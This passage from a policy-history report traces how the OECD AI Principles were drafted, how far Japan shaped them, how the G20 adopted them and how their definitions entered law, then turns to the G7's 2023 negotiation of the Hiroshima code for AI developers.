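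2. **Human-centred values and fairness:** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. To do so they should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination".
3. **Transparency and explainability:** AI actors should give people enough information to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to understand its outcome, and to challenge the outcome if it harms them.
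4. **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work appropriately throughout their lifecycle, even under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.
5. **Accountability:** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

The second part makes five recommendations to governments. The first two are to invest in research and open datasets, and to foster the infrastructure and data sharing that AI needs. The third is to adapt policies so that trustworthy systems can move from research into use, after tests in a controlled environment where appropriate. The last two are to prepare workers for change and to cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and ways of measuring progress.

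Four of the five principles include some version of the qualification that a duty should be appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of art". A developer who cannot explain a system's output because nobody yet knows how to has probably not breached the principles. Japan's 2017 draft guidelines made similar allowances.

### What the participants asked for

The background note to the Recommendation thanks the experts as a group and doesn't attribute any of the wording to individual members. The best evidence of what each side wanted comes from the public events held before the group met.

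Companies mostly asked for data, research money and flexible rules. At the 2016 forum, Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft wanted governments to modernise their laws on data access, copyright, trade secrets and liability, and to support privacy practices that made it easier to reuse data. Lynette Webb of Google pointed out that developers currently had to trade a model's accuracy against how well people could understand it. In December 2017, the OECD and MIC organised a workshop in Geneva during the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. Intellectual Property Watch reported that Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, who later joined the expert group, asked there for practical principles and continued public funding of research. Businesses could be fairly content with the Recommendation, which has provisions on research funding, open datasets and data trusts, and says governments should review their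 rules to encourage innovation.

Civil society groups concentrated on transparency and accountability. CSISAC, represented by Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pressed for both at the Paris conference. Rotenberg also joined the expert group. The clause that lets people challenge an outcome fits this campaign well, as does the requirement that they receive "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the logic behind the outcome.

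The evidence of the unions' influence is in the text of the principles. It lists internationally recognised labour rights among the values to respect, calls for people to be told when they are interacting with AI, "including in the workplace", and calls on governments to ensure a fair transition through social dialogue, meaning talks with employers and unions. Unions had the most obvious interest in these passages, though governments and OECD staff who worked on employment could also have suggested them.

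A few participants in the 2016 forum thought it might be necessary to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, but the 2019 principles don't prohibit any. The 36 governments would have struggled to reach consensus on a ban.

Japan set out what it wanted at a Geneva workshop that MIC helped to organise, held nine months before the expert group first met. Masahiko Tominaga, a MIC vice-minister, presented all nine principles from the 2017 draft and named loss of control as a risk that needed international discussion. According to the organisers' report, the participants then agreed that AI principles were needed. They stressed safety, fairness, privacy, security and inclusiveness, all supported by transparency and accountability. All of these appear in the 2019 Recommendation, but the participants' list did not include controllability.

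### Who put AI on the OECD's agenda

The main source crediting Japan is Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director responsible for science and technology, who attended the Takamatsu meeting as an observer. In *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, Wyckoff (2023) put the meeting under the heading "How it began" and reproduced Japan's handout of eight principles. He is a more credible source for this than a Japanese official would be, because he was describing the origins of his own organisation's work. However, his subject was the G7's role in governing AI, so he would naturally begin with a G7 meeting.

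The background note to the Recommendation starts with the forum of November 2016 and leaves out Takamatsu, but that forum was partly a result of Japan's campaign. The committee had held such forums since 2005, each on a new technical development, including cloud computing in 2009 and the internet of things in 2014. According to the OECD's announcement, *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), member countries chose AI for 2016 "with strong support" from MIC. The announcement also refers to the Takamatsu declaration. At the forum, Wyckoff thanked MIC for encouraging the OECD to look at AI policy, and Hirano presented the eight principles.

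Other officials agree. Perset told the Geneva workshop that the OECD had started its international dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership. Min, who chaired the session, also acknowledged the ministry's support and its early interest in the 2016 event, according to Carlos Guerrero's report, *AI: Intelligent machines, smart policies*. In 2024 Wyckoff's successor, Jerry Sheehan, told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". Perset and Min were speaking at an event MIC had helped to organise, and Sheehan to a Japanese magazine, so some of this was courtesy. But the 2016 announcement came before there was any success to share credit for.

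The G7 texts also helped the OECD to justify its work. Shortly before the Paris conference, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence* said that a G7 declaration had "mandated" the organisation to help ensure an open dialogue on human-centric AI. This overstated what ministers had agreed in Turin, where they promised to play that role themselves. But the claim could help the OECD, which needs its members' consent for new work.

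Japanese accounts, on the other hand, can overstate Japan's role. A record of contributions published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the start of the OECD's AI work to a forum that MIC held in Tokyo in March 2017. By then the OECD had held its own forum and announced a possible Recommendation.

The OECD would probably have written AI principles without Japan, though somewhat later. A computer had just beaten a Go champion, the White House and the British Parliament were both looking at AI, and the committee was due to choose a new technology in 2016 anyway. Japan got the OECD started early and arrived with the idea of international principles already worked out. It has a strong claim to have shaped the agenda, because it raised the idea first and kept pressing it.

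### Money and staff

Wyckoff's slide on Takamatsu also refers to an "Annex on AI Research Guidelines which fund OECD work". The annex to the Takamatsu declaration probably did not provide the funds, because its entry on AI offered collaboration and an exchange of information. Japanese budget records show that money reached the OECD by another route.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had made a yearly voluntary contribution to the OECD's digital committee since fiscal 2001, long before it took an interest in AI principles. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the contribution was €271,000 in fiscal 2015 and €291,000 in 2016, then almost doubled to €569,000 in 2017, the year of the Paris conference. Later payments stayed near that level, at about ¥70 million in fiscal 2018 and ¥74 million in 2019, according to MIC's annual budget review, *令和2年度行政事業レビューシート*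 (2020).

The timing suggests that AI was a reason for the increase, but the money was for the committee's work in general, which also included online security and consumer protection. The records do not give a separate sum for the Recommendation. The closest link between the money and a particular product is in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the OECD's main analytical work on AI from 2019. In its acknowledgements, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda thank MIC for its support "for this project". (The OECD first misprinted the ministry's name and later issued a correction.) The expert group also had help from MIT and the Emirati AI ministry, which each hosted a meeting.

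In an earlier budget review, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said its payments were meant to promote Japan's policies abroad and increase its voice in the field. It divided each year's payment by the number of Japanese chairs and vice-chairs on the committee and its working parties, which came to about 17 million yen per post in fiscal 2017. The ministry also noted that voluntary contributions from members paid for the OECD's important projects. Paying for such projects gives a government some say in which ones go ahead, though other members still have to accept the results.

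The ministry had also long sent a specialist to the OECD every year, and from 2017 it sent additional specialists to help with AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The most important was probably Nobuhisa Nishigata, who held posts at MIC before and after his time at the OECD. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, he describes working there from 2017 to 2021 as an economist and policy analyst on AI, including on "the scoping process and the development" of the principles. The Geneva workshop programme lists a colleague, Yuki Yokomori, as a MIC official seconded to the OECD. A third official, Kentaro Kotsuki, contributed to the expert group while working at MIC.

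Secretariat staff can influence a text considerably because they prepare the papers, summarise the discussions and often suggest compromises. Nishigata knew MIC's thinking well, and some of it probably reached the drafts. But he was one of several people on the team. Perset coordinated and edited the book they wrote together, and Carblanc and Wyckoff were above them both. No source attributes any clause of the Recommendation to Nishigata.

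MIC used the share of Japanese staff at the OECD as its measure of success. In the ministry's 2020 budget review, an outside reviewer asked whether more Japanese staff really meant that the OECD adopted more Japanese policy. The ministry replied that it expected to keep the share at around 4 to 5 per cent, and simply restated its assumption that this would help to get its policies reflected.

There is good evidence that Japan's resources made the OECD's work on AI easier and probably faster. The evidence does not establish that Japan paid for the Recommendation itself, or that the OECD included any content in return for the money.

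### Comparing the two texts

CAIDP describes Japan's eight principles as "very similar" to those the OECD adopted. This judgement is well informed, because CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg, had been in the expert group. To check it, the table compares the wording of the two sets, including the principle of collaboration that Japan added in 2017.

| Japanese principle | Closest provision in the OECD text of 2019 | Result |
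|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Principle 3, with new duties to inform people and let them challenge outcomes | Kept and extended |
| User assistance | None; "augmenting human capabilities" is one of the benefits named in principle 1 | Dropped |
| Controllability | "Capacity for human determination", an example of a safeguard in principle 2 | Dropped as a principle; a trace remains |
| Security | Principle 4 | Merged with safety |
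| Safety | Principle 4, with a limit of "unreasonable" risk | Merged with security |
| Privacy | One of the values in principle 2; also a risk to manage in principle 4 | Merged |
| Ethics | Dignity and autonomy, among the values in principle 2 | Merged and extended |
| Accountability | Principle 5 | Kept and extended |
| Collaboration (2017) | Interoperable technical standards, in the recommendations to governments | Dropped as a principle |
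| None | Inclusive growth and sustainable development; rule of law and democratic values; fairness; labour rights; traceability | New |

Six of the original eight subjects remain in some form, so CAIDP is right about the topics, but the two texts' requirements are much less similar.

Japan and the OECD treated transparency differently, for example. Japan wanted people to be able to explain and verify how a system behaves, which depends mainly on the system itself and matters most to engineers and inspectors. The OECD wanted AI actors to tell the people affected what they need to know, even if those people never examine the system. A bank could satisfy much of the OECD's principle by clearly explaining why it refused a loan and offering an appeal. Under Japan's principle, the bank would also have to be able to check how its model behaved.

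The OECD broadened accountability in a similar way. Japan's handout made researchers and developers accountable to users and others concerned. The OECD extended this to everyone active in a system's lifecycle and made them answerable for whether the system works properly. The wider scope also removed an exemption in Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for work in closed laboratories, because the OECD's definition of the lifecycle starts with design and data collection, and its safety principle applies to the whole lifecycle.

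Some of the OECD's wording is firmer than Japan's had become by 2017, when Japanese developers were to "pay attention to" security and take safety "into consideration". The OECD wrote that systems "should be robust, secure and safe", and that AI actors "should ensure traceability". These statements are still non-binding and qualified, but they describe a result to achieve, not only something to consider.

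The most important Japanese proposal missing from the 2019 principles is controllability. The announcement of the OECD's 2016 forum mentioned it alongside safety, and Yuko Harayama of Japan's Cabinet Office spoke there about "off switches" and research to keep AI controllable. The phrase that remained in the principles, "capacity for human determination", is an example of a safeguard for human rights and values. It probably means that a person should be able to make the final decision, and it does not clearly cover a system that its operators need to stop. A careful developer might infer from the safety principle that it should provide a way to stop the system, but the Council made this explicit only in 2024.

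It is unclear why the OECD dropped the controllability principle. The experts may have regarded control as part of safety and seen no need for a separate heading. Or people at these events may not have taken the more extreme risks very seriously. The organisers of the 2016 forum restricted it to AI for specific tasks, and at both the forum and the Geneva workshop Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath called human-like general AI a myth. Japan had also softened the principle by 2017, asking developers only to pay attention to controllability, so it was not in a strong position to insist on more.

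The OECD principles left out the idea of AI networking and MIC's broad definition of AI. They defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. This definition came from the expert group, and the OECD later published the group's work on the definition and the AI lifecycle as *Scoping the OECD AI principles*.

The comparison may slightly understate Japan's influence. In August 2018, a month before the expert group first met, Japan's advisers produced draft principles on the use of AI, which covered some topics that the guidelines for developers had left out. These draft principles could have contributed to the wider scope of the OECD's text.

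### Other possible sources of the wording

The remaining similarities are hard to trace to Japan because many other lists contained the same subjects. Two of these lists were presented at the 2016 forum itself. Bryson recommended the principles of robotics from a British research council, under which robots should be safe and secure, comply with the law, including on privacy, and have a legally responsible owner. Kutterer cited a list by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, which included transparency, privacy, protection against bias, and accountability "so that humans can undo unintended harm". Both lists, like the Japanese one presented the same afternoon, included privacy and some form of accountability.

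The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in early 2017, match the OECD's more closely on safety. Their safety principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and the OECD asks for systems that are robust, secure and safe "throughout their entire lifecycle". None of Japan's eight principles has a phrase like this. The OECD may have borrowed it, but its expert group had a subgroup working on the lifecycle and could easily have arrived at similar wording on its own.

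The engineers' association IEEE had a more direct channel, because Konstantinos Karachalios, who managed its standards body, sat in the expert group. The second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2017, had general principles on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. All five subjects appear in the OECD's text, while Japan's handout does not mention well-being or misuse. But the OECD had little need to take well-being from the IEEE. It had its own long-running work on the subject, and the theme of the ministerial meeting that adopted the principles was the digital transition for sustainable development.

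The European Union's expert group on AI is the most likely source of the phrase "trustworthy AI", which runs through the Recommendation but does not appear in Japan's principles. The group's draft *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* became public in December 2018, in time for the last two meetings of the OECD's experts, where two European Commission officials were present. The final version came out in April 2019, after the OECD's committee had approved its own text, so it cannot have been a model. The OECD's *Corrigendum Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) added the European guidelines to the book's list of AI principles, which had omitted them. Trust was already part of the OECD group's task in May 2018, so the Europeans may have contributed the word "trustworthy" more than the idea.

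The influence did not all run in one direction. The EU's draft listed accountability first among its requirements and also included human oversight, which is closer to Japan's principle of controllability than anything in the OECD's text. The OECD did not give human oversight its own heading, as it could have if it had simply been copying the EU.

The term Japan can best claim over these rivals is "human-centric". Harayama described a human-centred society at the 2016 forum, Carblanc noted a consensus there on the need for human-centric AI, and the G7 adopted the term at Turin. It then appears in the preamble to the Recommendation, and the heading of the second principle includes "human-centred values". The term is so broad that others could have thought of it independently, but it is the only one that can be traced through each stage from Japan's proposals to the OECD.

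Japan also had a clear idea of what form the principles should take. The Recommendation combines principles with advice to governments, much as MIC's officials had planned in their issues paper of December 2016. But Carblanc had publicly suggested a Council Recommendation a month before that paper, and both Carblanc and MIC already had the OECD's privacy guidelines as a model.

Japan's influence on the wording was therefore small. The OECD kept most of Japan's subjects, which also appeared in other lists, but dropped or reduced the two most distinctive to Japan, controllability and the networking of AI. Japan does not seem to have minded. On the day of adoption, Watanabe, a MIC vice-minister, said that his government wanted to take the discussion to the G20 on the basis of the Recommendation, according to *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), by the Permanent Delegation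 of Japan to the OECD.

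## How did the OECD principles reach the G20 and national law?

Japan held the G20 presidency when the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019, and the G20's ministers were due to meet in Tsukuba 17 days later. That left little time to negotiate new principles, but Japan could use the OECD's. OECD governments had known the wording since March, when the digital committee approved it, and the AI annex from the Tsukuba meeting is copied almost entirely from the Recommendation.

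AI was a small part of the meeting. In the joint statement, the G20 (2019) described it as the first to bring trade and digital ministers together. Three Japanese ministers chaired it, and all the G20's members attended, along with guests such as Singapore, Nigeria and Vietnam. The ministers gave AI four paragraphs. They first said they wanted to promote "innovation and investment", especially among small firms, for which AI is disproportionately expensive to adopt. In the third paragraph they listed the problems: labour market changes, privacy, security, ethics, new digital divides and the need to build capacity. The list does not include accidents or loss of control, though the annex contains the OECD's safety principle.

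Japan's contribution is easiest to see in the framing. The section on AI is headed "Human-centered Artificial Intelligence", and the ministers also endorsed a human-centred future society. They linked this to "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's plan to achieve growth and solve social problems by merging the physical and virtual worlds. Three international bodies had now used "human-centred", the term Japan favoured, and none had defined it.

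At the Osaka summit three weeks later, Prime Minister Abe chaired the session on innovation and AI, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)*. The leaders committed to a human-centred approach and welcomed the principles. The G20 Research Group, which lists the commitments made at each summit, put the words about welcoming the principles in square brackets, apparently because it regarded the human-centred approach as the commitment and the principles as background.

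### What the G20 copied and what it left out

A line-by-line comparison of the G20 annex with the OECD text shows no substantive change in the five principles or the five recommendations to governments. The G20 version has American spelling, a few different hyphens, and semicolons in place of some commas. A footnote acknowledges that the annex draws on the OECD.

The G20 copied the OECD text so closely that some provisions were an odd fit for its members. One asks governments to work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", although eight G20 countries did not belong to the OECD. Another, which China and Saudi Arabia supported, asks AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Their support was a smaller concession than it looks, because the text is non-binding and the provision is about what AI actors should do.

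The G20 did leave out nearly everything around the ten items:

| Part of the OECD text | What happened to it in the G20 annex |
|---|---|
| Preamble on AI's benefits and risks | Left out; the ministers' statement covers some of the same ground |
| Definitions of "AI system", "AI actors" and other terms | Left out |
| Recommendation that adherents "promote and implement" the principles, and a call on AI actors to do the same | Replaced by one sentence, in which the G20 "supports" them |
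| Special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises | Left out; the statement mentions small firms |
| Instruction to a committee to monitor implementation and report within five years | Left out |

Without the definitions, it is less clear whom the principles address. The OECD's broad definition of AI actors would cover, for example, a police force that uses facial recognition. The annex uses the term without defining it, so a government could more easily take it to mean only companies.

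The annex also has no procedure for revision, so it still has the 2019 wording. A government that relies on it alone is using a text that lacks the OECD's 2024 provision on stopping dangerous systems.

### The difference between "supports" and "takes note of"

The annex "supports" the five principles, which are mostly about what AI actors should do, but only "takes note" of the five recommendations, which are about what governments should do. The ministers were therefore more willing to tell developers how to behave than to accept advice about their own policies. In their joint statement, they likewise said they were "guided by" the principles but called the recommendations "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

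A government that never funds open datasets or retrains workers has not broken any agreement it made at Tsukuba. If it told its companies that they need not be accountable for their AI systems, it would contradict a principle it had supported, but it would still face no penalty.

Two international trade union bodies, ITUC and TUAC, regretted in their *ITUC/TUAC assessment of the G20 Summit in Osaka* that the leaders' declaration did not explicitly mention fair transitions for workers affected by AI, which they said the G20 AI Principles had endorsed. But the passage on fair transitions is among the recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only taken note of.

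The ministers most likely chose the softer "takes note of" to accommodate one or more of the six G20 countries that had not signed the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. With stronger wording, these countries would have been accepting policy advice from an organisation they did not belong to. The other 13 countries in the G20 had signed the full text, including its recommendations to governments, less than three weeks earlier, and the weaker verb did not release them from that commitment. This explanation is an inference from the list of signatories, as the adopted texts do not record what any delegation asked for.

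The public record does show how the positions of four important members differed before the meeting:

- **The United States** took part in the OECD's expert group and signed the Recommendation.
- **Russia** took part in the expert group as a non-member but did not sign.
- **China** had nobody in the group and did not sign either, an absence that Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) pointed out at the time. China did have a stake in the G20's digital work, which began under its presidency in 2016.
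- **India** did not sign.

All four accepted the Tsukuba text. In the statement's section on trade, the ministers attributed some views only to "many members", a usual way to show that others disagreed. The paragraphs on AI use "we" or "the G20" throughout, so no member insisted on a visible reservation. This is good evidence that China, Russia and India had no strong objection to the principles, but it does not show that they intended to apply them.

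### Who signed the OECD text afterwards

Countries that endorsed the G20's version still had to sign the OECD's Recommendation separately to become adherents to it. The table shows how the number of adherents has grown. The 2023 figure comes from the OECD's (2024) implementation report to its Council, and the next from the OECD's (2024) announcement of the revised principles. The last is a sum based on Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which counts ten non-member states.

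| Date | Adherents | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 42 | 36 OECD members and 6 other countries |
| December 2023 | 46 | 38 OECD members and 8 other countries |
| May 2024 | 47 | The same, with the European Union |
| June 2025 | 49 | 38 OECD members, 10 other countries and the European Union |

The official count may lag behind, since the OECD still gave 47 on its overview page in January 2026.

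The number of signatories has grown slowly. The two extra OECD members are Colombia and Costa Rica, which had already signed as non-members in 2019. The only new signatories by the end of 2023 were Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. None of the six G20 countries that had supported the principles without signing the Recommendation had signed it by then, but Saudi Arabia did in June 2025.

The G20 therefore gave the principles a much wider political audience, but it did not quickly lead to formal adherence. China and Russia could support the principles through the G20 annex without submitting to the OECD's monitoring, so they had little reason to adhere formally.

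### What the policy counts measure

The OECD's evidence that governments act on the principles is mostly a count of policies. Its 2024 report found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one. In 2017, only a few countries had one. By January 2024, the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by adherents and the European Union.

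These figures come from governments. Twice a year, the OECD asks an official contact in each jurisdiction to describe new policies in a structured survey. For the 2024 report, it also sent a questionnaire to the delegates to its working party on AI, who also represent governments. Asking officials is a reasonable way to find out which policies exist, because they know about programmes that an outsider would miss. But a government has little reason to report that its strategy changed nothing, so the answers are poor evidence of whether the policies work.

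The count also cannot show that the OECD principles caused the policies. OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* refers to more than 1,000 reported initiatives that "follow the OECD AI Principles". But some of the policies in the 2024 report are older than the principles, such as a French law of 2016 on the algorithms that government uses, listed under transparency. The report also lists Japan's own guidelines for AI research and development among those "largely aligned" with the OECD text. MIC's advisers finished the draft of those guidelines in 2017, before the OECD principles existed, so if either text influenced the other, the Japanese draft influenced the OECD's.

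Comparing adherents with countries that have not signed would be more informative. The database lists an average of about 18 initiatives per adherent (counting the European Union as one) and about seven for each of the other jurisdictions. But most adherents are wealthy countries with big research budgets and long experience of filling in OECD surveys, so they would probably have reported more policies even without signing.

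Governments had reported about 400 initiatives on data, computing and other infrastructure, more than 300 on inclusive growth and well-being, and about 290 on research and development. For robustness, security and safety, the report gives no total, only examples such as laws on self-driving cars and a planned Turkish inventory of national data. Its conclusion on each of the five principles is still that "evidence indicates progress" by adherents. This conclusion is weak because the report's method sets no standard that a country could fail to meet.

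There is better evidence that the principles influenced the wording of national policies. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles. According to the report, the principles that Israel and the United Kingdom apply across sectors also reflect the OECD's. These claims are fairly specific, though the first four are again governments' accounts of themselves.

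Changes in conduct are harder to find. The most convincing examples in the report are requirements for public bodies. Canadian federal institutions that plan to automate administrative decisions must publish an assessment of the system's impact before they launch it. Dutch public authorities must assess how an algorithm would affect fundamental rights. However, the report does not establish that either government acted because of the OECD, and neither rule applies to companies that develop AI for the market. The OECD also describes arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare".

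In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published an index that tracks how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. It combines indicators from the OECD's database with new ones, which could reduce the dependence on simple counts of policies. But according to a summary of the index, the OECD focuses on the five recommendations to governments. The index therefore measures things like investment and skills, and a country could score well even if its developers ignored the principles on safety and accountability.

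### The definition that entered law

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has the clearest route into binding law of any part of it. In a statute, the definition determines which products the law covers, and therefore which companies have duties under it.

The 2019 definition referred only to objectives set by people. In November 2023 the OECD Council revised it to say that an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs, which may include content, and that its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The new wording clearly covers generative AI and no longer assumes that a person has defined every objective. The Council also recognised that some systems continue to adapt after deployment. MIC had made this ability the test of whether software was AI, whereas the OECD treats it as a feature that systems have to different degrees.

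According to the 2024 report, both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the revised definition. Both texts were still in preparation when the OECD changed its wording, which made adoption easier. The OECD's account of the revision mentions a "window of opportunity" in 2023, which may refer to these negotiations. Other bodies' wording also influenced the OECD, which says it replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly to match "other international processes".

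This is strong evidence that OECD wording can become law, but the wording is a definition and contains none of the principles. Legislators could use the same definition in a law that bans AI systems or in one that subsidises them. The AI Act's duties, such as technical documentation and transparency for high-risk systems, have legal force because European legislators wrote them into the Act. Those duties resemble the OECD's principles on transparency and accountability, and the OECD says countries have begun to turn its principles into binding rules. But the same subjects also appeared in the EU's own ethics guidelines and many other lists, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence of OECD influence than a copied definition.

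The OECD also names the United States, Japan and the United Nations among the users of its definitions. Its lists include both legislation and guidance, so they are a poor measure of how many laws contain the text. For the United States, the 2024 report cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework, which draws on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems.

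The G20 had no visible part in bringing the OECD's definitions into law, since its annex omits them. The definitions could reach European law more directly, because many of the governments negotiating the new laws were OECD members and had approved the revised wording.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The G7 had meanwhile produced another body, which later merged with the OECD's work. In December 2018, Canada and France, which held the G7 presidency in 2018 and 2019 respectively, announced plans for an international panel on AI. The OECD's 2019 background note lists the panel among the initiatives its committee should take into account. The plan became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brings together governments and outside experts for research and practical projects. GPAI began work in June 2020, after G7 declarations in 2019 and 2020, according to the ITU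 Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*.

The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 15 founding members of GPAI, among them Japan, the United States, India and the European Union. The OECD hosted GPAI from the beginning. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi chaired by India, the OECD and GPAI combined their work on AI under GPAI's name. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD.

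A country that wants to join must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation and pay €20,000 a year. The first requirement gives governments a practical reason to adhere, which the G20 annex never did. Saudi Arabia adhered eight months before it became a member, and may have done so partly to gain membership.

India was not among the adherents the OECD listed in December 2023, but it had belonged to GPAI, whose work is based on the OECD principles, since its founding. It has therefore been much closer to the OECD's work on AI than China or Russia, which do not belong to GPAI.

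Japan used GPAI to support its next project, the Hiroshima principles and code. It hosted the partnership's summit in November 2022, and in December 2023 it proposed a third centre to support GPAI's experts, after those in Montreal and Paris. The new centre opened in Tokyo on 1 July 2024 to promote research in line with the principles and code. Its secretary-general is Yuko Harayama, who had spoken for Japan's Cabinet Office at the OECD's forum in 2016.

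## How was the Hiroshima code negotiated in 2023?

Japan took over the G7 presidency in January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the officials preparing that spring's meeting of digital ministers concentrated on "interoperability", according to slides by Nishigata, who had returned to MIC from the OECD. This meant making different countries' AI rules and standards compatible, so that a company could, for example, reuse a risk assessment from one country in another.

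### From Takasaki to the leaders' mandate

The ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. AI was one of six themes, and most of what they agreed on AI followed the original plan. They endorsed an action plan on interoperability, which included a workshop or round table on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They also wanted more developing countries to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

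The ministers devoted one paragraph of the declaration to generative AI. In it, they recognised a need to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges, and planned further discussions. But Asia News Network (2023) reported that ChatGPT dominated the talks at the meeting, and quoted a participant who called them "very intense".

Three weeks later, at a working lunch in Hiroshima on 19 May, the leaders agreed on the "Hiroshima AI process", Swift reported for Reuters in *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*. In the communiqué the next day, the leaders told ministers to set up a G7 working group and cooperate with the OECD and GPAI.

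In this mandate, the leaders asked only for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" and did not mention a code of conduct. Later accounts suggest a broader mandate. CAIDP, for example, describes it as a direction to develop an international framework. The leaders suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. They did not list safety, although the ministers at Takasaki had mentioned it.

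### What the governments were worried about

Japan set up the working group on 30 May, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023). Its members were the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, so it could start at once. It met on 31 May and 5 July.

In June, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. Every government that replied named disinformation and the associated manipulation of opinion as a risk. Most also named threats to privacy and intellectual property infringement. The OECD drafted its report in July and August, and the ministers later summarised the main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The governments also saw opportunities, such as higher productivity and better healthcare.

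A survey of G7 governments has only a handful of respondents, and the OECD cautioned in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) that the results were a snapshot from the first half of the year. Those few answers were still enough for Japan, which needed to know what its partners could agree on. Takemi, in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, argues that questionnaires and meetings like these gave the participants a shared vocabulary. Takemi has advised the Japanese government, but the argument fits the sequence of events, since the members compared their concerns before they tried to agree on what companies should do.

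### Why the G7 chose a code for developers

When the working group first met on 31 May, the United States and the European Union were already drawing up a voluntary code for AI companies. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced this the same day at a meeting of their joint Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden. According to Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), she expected a draft "within weeks".

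Vestager argued that a voluntary code could fill the gap until the EU's AI Act took effect. That would take two or three years "in the best possible case", while the technology was developing "by the month". She hoped that Canada, Britain, Japan and India would join, as The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported. According to the law firm Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), the code would cover matters such as risk audits and transparency, and the EU and the United States would put it before G7 leaders as a joint proposal.

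The G7 adopted the idea on 7 September, when its ministers met online with the OECD and GPAI. They committed to developing a code for organisations that build advanced AI systems, and called this "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" (G7, 2023). The G7 code probably absorbed the transatlantic one. Both were voluntary texts for the same companies, and the EU and the United States had intended theirs for the G7 from the start.

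The ministers wrote that they had begun with developers because developers "play a critical role in this moment", although those who deploy and use AI share responsibility for its risks. Beginning with developers was also more practical. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, points out that most of the companies developing advanced AI were based in G7 countries. A government could therefore approach many of them directly. Guidance for users would have had to suit schools, hospitals, banks and many other organisations, each already subject to different national rules.

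A voluntary code was also quick to negotiate, since no parliament had to pass it. The Japanese government's own account of the process cites Matsuo, who thought it very important that the whole framework was ready within seven months, because the technology was changing so fast.

### How the text changed between September and December

The September statement lists ten possible principles for developers. On 13 October the G7 released a fuller draft with eleven, which the European Commission reproduced in a public survey. Readers can compare the two versions using the copy of the survey completed by the consultancy EY (2023).

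| Subject | Ministers' list, 7 September | Draft for consultation, 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the system's life |
| Vulnerabilities after release | "Endeavor to" identify and mitigate them | Identify and mitigate them and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse |
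| Sharing information | Work towards responsible sharing | Also work towards reporting incidents |
| Risk management policies | Develop and disclose | Develop, implement and disclose |
| Research priorities | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks |
| Training and other input data | No item; ministers promised to keep considering copyright and data protection | "Appropriate data input controls and audits" |

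Most of these changes made the text more demanding. Japan's guidelines had become less demanding as they were drafted in Tokyo in 2016 and 2017, with "ensure" changed to "pay attention to". The G7's officials had less reason to be cautious in 2023 because their text applied to a few advanced systems, whereas MIC's covered almost any software that learned from data and could connect to a network.

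Some wording became milder later. In the final version, developers are to use watermarks and similar techniques only "where technically feasible", a qualification that appears in slides by Iida but not in the October draft. The audits of input data also disappeared, and the final item instead covers data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

Outsiders had little time to influence the negotiations. Věra Jourová, another vice-president of the Commission, went to Kyoto on 8 and 9 October for the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum and to launch the consultation, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). The consultation survey opened on 13 October and closed a week later. The Commission wanted the answers to inform its position in the G7 talks. It then had ten days to read them, settle that position and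 negotiate with the other members.

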